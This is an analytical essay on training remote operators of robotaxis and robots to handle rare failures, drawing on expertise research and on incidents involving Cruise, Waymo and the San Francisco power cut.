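A similar approach has helped people compare faces. White and colleagues' feedback training had improved performance on new faces only among poor performers. In *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (2021), Alice Towler and colleagues instead told novices to concentrate on the features specialist examiners look at, such as ears, scars and freckles. The six-minute training improved accuracy by 6%, about half of the examiners' advantage over untrained people.

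Someone who has learned the right cues may still be too reluctant to report impostors when they are rare. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became reluctant to report rare mismatched faces, but only when they got feedback on their accuracy. A passport office might therefore need one kind of practice to teach officers the cues and another to keep them expecting impostors.

Kahneman and Klein report that the course on the neonatal nurses' signs of infection has spread widely through the profession, but they give no figures on whether nurses who took it catch infections earlier. A story Klein has told elsewhere suggests that newcomers probably need practice with combinations of signs as well as the list. A new nurse noticed that a baby was sleepy, its heel prick was still bleeding and its temperature was drifting down, but she had an innocent explanation for each sign.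 A more experienced colleague saw the signs together and recognised an infection.

Robot companies could teach some cues immediately, such as a robot endlessly repeating the same action. But there may be no veteran to interview about the quirks of a new software version, so somebody would first have to find the cues in the fleet's records.

### Learning from a panel

ShadowBox is a method for training people to make decisions that have no answer anyone can look up. Neil Hintze, a New York firefighter, devised it, and Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it further. The trainee works through a written scenario that stops at several points. At each one, the trainee ranks a few options, such as what to do first or what to find out next, and writes down the reasons. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why. The experts record their rankings and reasons once,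 in advance, and any number of trainees can learn from them.

Klein and Joseph Borders tested the method in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (2016) with American soldiers and marines who had to deal with civilians in tense situations. After about half a day of training, the trainees' rankings matched the experts' more than a quarter better than those of untrained people. The test measured agreement with experts, so it doesn't show whether the trainees handled real encounters any better.

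The method also needs people who are already experts. A fire service has officers with decades of experience, while a robotaxi company may have operators with two years. By the earlier estimate, each of those operators would have seen a once-per-million-mile failure once or twice.

This objection seems weaker for operating robots than for most jobs, because the panel wouldn't have to rely on intuition. Its members could watch a recording several times, see what happened next, ask an engineer what the software had detected and argue about it for an hour. Operators could then practise recognising in seconds what had taken the panel an hour to work out. The objection still applies if the recording is inconclusive, because trainees would then be learning the panel's guess.

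### What robotaxi companies do

Letters from the companies to Senator Markey describe several kinds of manufactured practice. The table covers the four with the most detail.

| Company | Before operators work alone | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Lectures, shadowing, playback of recorded events, supervised live work and a test for each type of request | Retraining and recertification every six months |
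| May Mobility | A course lasting several days, simulations, then supervised work with vehicles on private and public roads | New simulations based on sessions that agents could have handled better |
| Motional | About 60 days of classes, closed-course practice and supervised work | Regular training, including on new situations |
| Tesla | Classes, time behind the wheel and simulated versions of real cases | Extra coaching when an audit reveals a gap in knowledge |

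None of the four says how many rare failures a trainee sees, or whether trainees get better at recognising new ones. Their methods still have sensible features. Waymo's recordings contain real streets and real mistakes by the software. May Mobility's simulations concentrate practice on known weaknesses, and one agent's bad session can be used to train the others. However, somebody has to notice that the session went badly, and the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin looked like a success during the session.

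Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder is an extreme case because, as of February 2026, agents had used it only in training. Moving the car slowly is simple, but judging when to start while lorries pass at full speed is probably hard, and may be the hardest part to simulate. Without any live uses, Waymo couldn't check whether agents who did well in training would also do well on a real road.

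Skills also fade when people don't use them. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), a review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, found that people lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demand accuracy than on tasks that demand speed. Recognising a rare failure is a mental task that demands accuracy, so Waymo's six-monthly recertification is a reasonable precaution. A session that covers each failure once could refresh what agents know, but an agent who had never learned to recognise a failure would need many more examples.

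### What a recording can't answer

A recording can show a trainee whether a van stayed parked, but not what would have happened if the car had taken a different path. That requires a simulator that models how other road users would have reacted.

If simulated cyclists always give way, trainees will learn that it is safe to send a car in front of a cyclist. This could be worse than no practice, because they would get prompt, clear and frequent feedback that was wrong. A company could reduce the risk by using recordings mainly for questions of fact, and by having reviewers judge any path that the real car didn't take.

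When a software update makes recordings of a robot's behaviour out of date, a company may be able to run the old sensor data through the new software to see what requests it would now send to operators.

Artificial cases can contain signs that give them away, as airports have already found. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic. Some fake items seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle, while others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images in which the machine had added the item to loose things in a tray, but only 8% of those in which it had added the item to a bag.

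A screener could therefore get a good score partly by spotting bad fakes. In the covert tests, screeners with better scores also found more real items, which suggests that their scores didn't come only from spotting fakes. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the planted ones, as one would expect if some planted images were too easy.

Remote operators might recognize a planted request by the wrong weather or slightly sharper video. They could then be careful with that case and relax with the others. The company could check for this by mixing planted and live cases, then asking operators afterwards which were which. If they could tell, the company would have to fix the planted material before trusting the scores.

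### When trainees know what is coming

Even perfectly realistic practice may not require people to recognise the problem for themselves. Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams showed this in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013) by giving 18 airline pilots three emergencies that pilots have to practise regularly, including an engine failure. The pilots responded well and similarly when the emergencies came as they usually do in training, but when the emergencies were unexpected, their responses were less appropriate and varied a great deal from pilot to pilot.

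The pilots had practised what to do far more than how to work out what was happening. An operator who takes a lesson called "school buses" has the same problem, because the title reveals what the operator would have to recognise in a live case.

Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. One group of pilots practised varied problems in an unpredictable order, while another practised in a more predictable way. The first group did better when a new problem surprised them. Robot companies could copy this cheaply by mixing different failures with routine cases, without warning operators which is coming. Most of the cases should probably be harmless, or operators will learn to expect trouble only in training.

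### Failures missing from the library

A library contains only failures that somebody has recorded or imagined. Companies can vary the weather, the traffic or the type of vehicle in a known failure, as good modules already do, but this doesn't produce new kinds of failure. For example, before San Francisco's blackout, practice with one dark traffic light at a time would have taught agents the right answer to each request, but not what to do when hundreds of cars needed an answer at once.

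Practice helps with failures outside the library only if they share signs with the failures in it. Companies could test this by training one group of operators on nine kinds of failure and giving another group the same amount of practice with routine cases. Both groups would then judge a tenth kind that neither had seen, mixed in with harmless scenes. The companies would have to repeat the test with a different kind left out each time, in case the tenth happened to resemble one of the others. If the first group did no better than the second, companies could rely on practice only for the failures they had thought to include.

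## Which fallback tasks can support skilled intuition

According to Kahneman and Klein, auditors who are skilled with "hard" data, such as accounts receivable (the money customers owe a firm), may do much less well with "soft" data, such as signs of fraud. Shanteau told them this in personal correspondence, so it is more an illustration than a finding, but it fits their argument. An auditor can check receivables by asking customers what they owe, and will do so on many audits. Fraud is rare and deliberately hidden, and an auditor who misses it may never find out.

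Kahneman and Klein add that when expertise is fractionated like this, professionals and the people watching them find it hard to tell where the skill stops. The question of whether remote operators can become experts therefore needs a separate answer for each task, because a single answer for the whole job would mix tasks that teach operators something every day with tasks that come up once in a career.

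The table rates seven tasks. The ratings are estimates based on the evidence about cues, exposure and feedback, because no company publishes enough data to settle them.

| Task | Validity of cues | Frequency for one operator | Feedback | Can skilled intuition form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing around an obstacle | High | High, but falling as software improves | Prompt, if the operator sees what the car does next | Yes, for common obstacles |
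| Retrying a failed grasp | High if the problem is visible, lower if it takes touch to detect | Probably high for warehouse arms | Clear within seconds | Yes |
| Reading a signal or sign | Very high | High | Poor, since a wrong answer often does no visible harm | Operators already have it, but they need a check against lapses |
| Judging an emergency scene | Mixed | Low, and scenes vary | Patchy | In part, more likely for specialists |
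| Moving a vehicle after a collision | Low if someone could be underneath | Very low | Often late | No |
| Handling many requests at once in a power cut | High, but only for someone who can see the whole fleet | Very low | Late | No |
| Stopping a humanoid that fails near a person | Unknown | Probably low | Clear after an injury, easy to miss after a near miss | No, on present evidence |

### Tasks that live work can teach

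Among robotaxi fallback tasks, getting past obstacles has the strongest case for supporting skilled intuition. Motional gives the example of a blocked pick-up area, where an agent might suggest two consecutive lane changes to get the car past instead of waiting for the traffic to clear. The agent can see what is in the way, similar cases come up often, and the car either gets through or doesn't. The agent has often moved on before the outcome is clear, but a short clip would show them what happened. The favourable rating applies to parked vans and rows of cones but not to a washed-out road, even if the software sends both under the same heading.

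An operator who helps a warehouse robot arm pick up parcels probably has even better conditions for developing skilled intuition. This rating is based only on those conditions, not on measurements of how well such operators judge.

Operators already know how to read a traffic light when they start the job, but they can still get it wrong. Koopman's *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* describes a remote assistant who told a Waymo car in San Francisco that a red light was green. The car entered the junction and had a mishap with a crossing vehicle that had right of way, though nobody was seriously hurt. More practice would probably not have helped, since the assistant had presumably been reading traffic lights for years. A better safeguard would be for the car to refer the question to a second person whenever the first answer contradicts the car's own reading of the light or the movement of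 the cross traffic.

Emergency scenes are harder because an operator can easily see a hose across the road but may not know where the next fire engine needs to park. Fire commanders know this sort of thing, and a remote operator can ask them. According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), when a robotaxi is in firefighters' way, they try hand signals first, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control to the firefighters so they can move it. Operators may most need to learn to ask the right question quickly, which is much easier to teach than firefighting.

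### What Cruise's remote staff knew

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. Cruise had the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigate, and filed the firm's report with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from that report and an engineering analysis.

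| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.8 seconds | The car stops, then starts to pull over about a twentieth of a second later |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff in Arizona connect, apparently with slightly delayed video and sound |
| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to rest, after its software has detected a slipping wheel |
| 2 minutes | A bystander calls 911 |
| 8 minutes | Emergency crews reach the scene and ask the remote staff to keep the car still |
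| 20 minutes | Cruise's incident team rates the crash as a minor collision |
| 2 hours | Cruise raises the rating to major |
| 6 hours | An engineer tells colleagues that the car drove on with the woman underneath |

A Cruise employee interviewed some of the remote staff, who were contractors, on 10 and 12 October and took notes. One operator had seen "ped flung onto hood of AV. You could see and hear the bumps". Another had seen that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two operators only after Cruise had laid off much of its workforce, and neither gave the firm an interview.

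According to the notes, one remote operator knew that the car had hit a person and another knew that it had moved afterwards, but neither remark shows that anyone realised the woman was under the car as it moved. The notes therefore don't fully support Koopman's conclusion that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. Evidence of the dragging was visible on a side camera, which showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

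It is also unclear when the remote staff connected. Dan Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, quotes a message from Cruise's chief operating officer saying that the car had moved one or two lengths before they did. Koopman's timeline better explains how the operator saw the car pulling over. On either account, the car started moving before anyone could have advised it. An operator who connected after five seconds would have had less than four seconds to understand the scene and stop the car.

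The remote staff's later actions are clearer. They described the crash as a minor collision, and Cruise's incident team used that description when it set its first rating. There is no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise called the emergency services. A Cruise employee preparing to brief federal regulators the next day planned to explain the pull-over by saying that remote assistance had classified the collision as minor. That can't be why the car set off, because nobody could have classified the collision in a twentieth of a second.

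So poor intuition among remote staff did not cause the dragging. They might not have prevented it even if the car had waited for them, since they called the crash minor after at least one of them had seen a person on the bonnet. They had little chance to learn better, because this was, according to Cruise, its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. At that rate, a full-time operator with a Waymo agent's share of miles would see such an injury about every seven years.

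### A child in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a crash that ended much better. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had hurried into the road between two stopped vehicles. The car had been travelling at 17 mph but braked before hitting her, and it stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

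A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. Koopman thinks Cruise's remote staff should have done the same, but the agent's response is weak evidence of intuitive skill. Calling 911 after a car hits a child is a rule anyone can follow. The decision to move the car was also easier than it would have been in San Francisco, because the girl had walked away and couldn't be underneath. Eleven days earlier, an agent in the same town had given the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Nothing suggests it was the same person, but staff at one centre can evidently handle a collision properly and still make a mistake about a school bus.

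Agents may not always get to decide whether a car pulls over after a collision. Waymo told Senator Markey that it designs its cars to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not an agent has confirmed it. A car that does this alone has to determine whether anyone is trapped, which Cruise's software failed to do.

### The San Francisco power cut

Almost all the requests that Waymo's cars sent to agents during the power cut of December 2025 were easy to answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day and occasionally requested confirmation that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they had worked in smaller outages.

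The trouble was the number of requests. Suppose 70 agents each take a minute per request, so together they can answer 4,200 an hour. If 6,000 an hour come in, 900 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and a new request will take about 13 minutes to reach an agent. The queue would be just as long if the agents had perfect judgment but worked at the same speed.

The decisions that mattered were about the whole fleet, such as when to stop taking passengers and which cars to move first. According to a post from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving them in a certain order. Agents who handle one car at a time can't work out that order. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure".

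A manager has very few chances to develop a feel for such decisions. Even so, Waymo had some warning. SFMTA says that during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, San Francisco's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without an effective response, until the mayor texted the company. An organisation can learn from one event like that by changing its plans, which is more realistic than waiting for its managers to acquire intuition. Zoox, for instance, says it monitors workload at its centres and, if necessary, will reduce the number of robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move sessions to another centre.

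### A humanoid near a person

A humanoid that loses its balance beside a child may hit the floor in about a second. In that time, an operator in a headset would have to see the stumble through a delayed video link, work out which way the robot was falling and choose a response, so the robot's own control software will have to handle most of the fall. The operator can do more in slower failures, such as when a robot carrying a hot pan stops responding properly and someone walks towards it.

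The signs in that situation may well be reliable, because people are used to judging where somebody is walking. But operators would need to learn how a particular robot behaves when it is failing, and each household has different people and rooms. If the robot misses someone by a few centimetres, the operator may not notice. I can think of no other task in the table that is so dangerous and that operators would know so little about. A company would do better to keep people away from the robot during risky chores than to count on an operator's reactions.

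### Is it safe to stop?

When nobody knows what to do, the robot usually stops. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if a remote specialist doesn't reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. Stopping gives people time to think, and it works well when the scene won't get worse while the robot waits.

During the power cut in San Francisco, an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way, according to city records. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. The city's 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline in all, including one that lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFMTA accepts that the harm robotaxis did is difficult to separate from the effects of the power cut, but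 these cases are specific enough to show that a stationary car can be dangerous.

Cruise's crash shows the opposite danger. The car drove on to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, which despite its name means only a stable stop. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because the public had criticized earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. If so, designing the cars to avoid blocking traffic contributed to a worse problem.

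A car that may have hit a person should stay still until someone has located that person, but an undamaged car blocking an ambulance should move, so no single rule about stopping will cover both cases. If an ambulance is waiting behind a car that has just hit someone, the operator should ask a person at the scene to look under the car, since its cameras may not see there.

### Checklists, time and second opinions

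A checklist is most useful where operators have no skilled intuition for it to interfere with. In the skin-diagnosis experiment that Larrick and Feiler describe, a list of visible features helped residents but made dermatologists less accurate. By the same reasoning, a company might give operators a checklist for collisions but let them handle parked vans without one.

The list also has to be short enough for people to use. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, but at least one person told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned it that night because it was "too manually intensive". Before an operator lets a car move after a collision, three questions might be enough:

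- Where is everyone the car could have hit?
- Could anyone be under it?
- Have the emergency services been called?

Rules fail on new cases too. Asking an agent to confirm a dark traffic light was a sensible rule until a third of the city lost power. "Never move after a collision" would be a bad rule for a car stopped on a railway crossing. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers in Klein's tradition generally distrust attempts to impose universal rules on decisions in complex situations, and these examples support that view. But operators have no skilled intuition for such cases either. A rule for a once-in-a-career event only has to do better than the first impression of someone who has never seen one, provided that somebody has the authority to override it.

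Companies can look for gaps in their rules in advance. Kahneman and Klein both like Klein's premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already ended in disaster and each member takes two minutes to write down why. People think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain. A robotaxi company's team might well have thought of a citywide power cut in which hundreds of cars sent requests for help at once.

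When a stopped robot is in nobody's way, the operator can also take longer to reason. Koopman guesses that a person might need 45 seconds or a minute to understand a chaotic scene, far longer than the few seconds a Waymo request usually takes. Knowing what happened beforehand would help. In NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers*, the psychologist Jing Feng and colleagues propose that operators watch vehicles more closely so that they can anticipate trouble. They haven't tested the idea yet, and Feng says people monitor two vehicles very well but do significantly worse with four. Waymo has about 43 cars per agent, so it could do this only for the few cars near a fire or a crash.

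Operators could also use the extra time to get a second opinion. Motional keeps supervisors on site for agents to consult, and Waymo's supervisors support its overseas agents during live work. The second person should answer before hearing the first one's answer, or the second opinion will add little. Second opinions double the work, so a company would have to suspend them for easy questions when the queue is long.

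### When to use an algorithm

Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for replacing a person's judgment with an algorithm. Crossing a dark junction meets these conditions fairly well, but moving a car after it has hit someone does not.

| Condition | Crossing a dark junction | Moving after hitting a person |
|---|---|---|
| The list of variables is adequate | Probably: the signal, other traffic and news of a power cut | Doubtful: Cruise's software briefly detected the woman's legs but did not classify them |
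| There is a reliable, measurable outcome | Mostly: whether the car crossed without a conflict | Partly: it may take an investigation to tell which movement caused an injury |
| There are many similar cases | Yes: over 7,000 in one day | No |
| The benefit justifies the cost | Yes | Probably, because the harm is so severe |
| Changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete | Yes, while traffic law stays the same | Uncertain, since new vehicles have different shapes and sensors |

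Waymo is moving in this direction for junctions where the traffic lights are out. After the power cut, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross these junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue in the next power cut, which training agents would not do. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, at a hearing in March, San Francisco's supervisors were not convinced that Waymo's promised changes were enough.

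An algorithm can work even when the events it deals with are rare. Kahneman and Klein give the example of personal loans, where few borrowers default but algorithms have largely replaced loan officers and made decisions fairer and faster. Lenders have records of a great many loans and can easily tell whether each was repaid. A robot failure that each operator sees once in a career might still happen hundreds of times across a fleet, which could be enough for software to learn from if the cases are alike.

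Somebody still has to supervise the algorithm and notice when conditions change. Kahneman and Klein warn that this is difficult because people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions.

### Giving rare cases to specialists

A company can also give its rare cases to fewer operators. By the earlier estimate, each of Waymo's 294 full-time operators would see a failure that happens once per million miles about 0.7 times a year. If a team of 50 handled all 208 of the fleet's cases each year, each member would see 4.2 a year and reach 20 in about five years instead of 28. That is still slow, particularly if the software changes in the meantime, but it would give people a realistic chance to learn.

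Waymo already has something like this in its Event Response Team. Waymo doesn't give the team's size, but all of its members are in the United States, as are about half of all agents, so the team probably fills no more than about 147 of the 294 posts. If a type of failure happened once per million miles and always went to the team, each member would then handle at least 1.4 cases a year on average.

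Making the team smaller gives each member more practice but leaves fewer people on duty. Fifty people working 40 hours a week can keep about 12 on duty around the clock. Ten people would each see about 21 cases a year, but only two or three would be on duty at a time, and two crashes in the same minute could occupy everyone on duty.

Specialists would also need ordinary work to keep their sense of what is normal. If the team covered ten kinds of failure, each occurring once per million miles, each member would get about 42 cases a year, or less than one a week. That would leave plenty of time for ordinary cases such as parked vans.

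The larger difficulty is getting the right cases to the team. Software can send it every collision, but not a dangerous case that has been misclassified as routine. An ordinary operator then has to notice that something is odd and pass the case on, which is at least easier than solving the problem.

Passing a case on can also lose information. At Cruise, remote staff in Arizona had seen a person on the bonnet and the car moving afterwards. The crisis team in San Francisco still spent hours discussing the crash without knowing that the car had dragged the person. An engineer finally worked this out from the remote assistance centre's data. A specialist who takes over a case should therefore hear directly from the first operator and watch the recording of what happened before the robot asked for help.

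A specialist team is also easy to overwhelm. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said at the March hearing that the surge in requests had delayed replies both to its cars and to first responders calling its hotline. The people who answer that hotline need to be kept free of ordinary requests, even if that means paying experienced staff to sit idle on most days.
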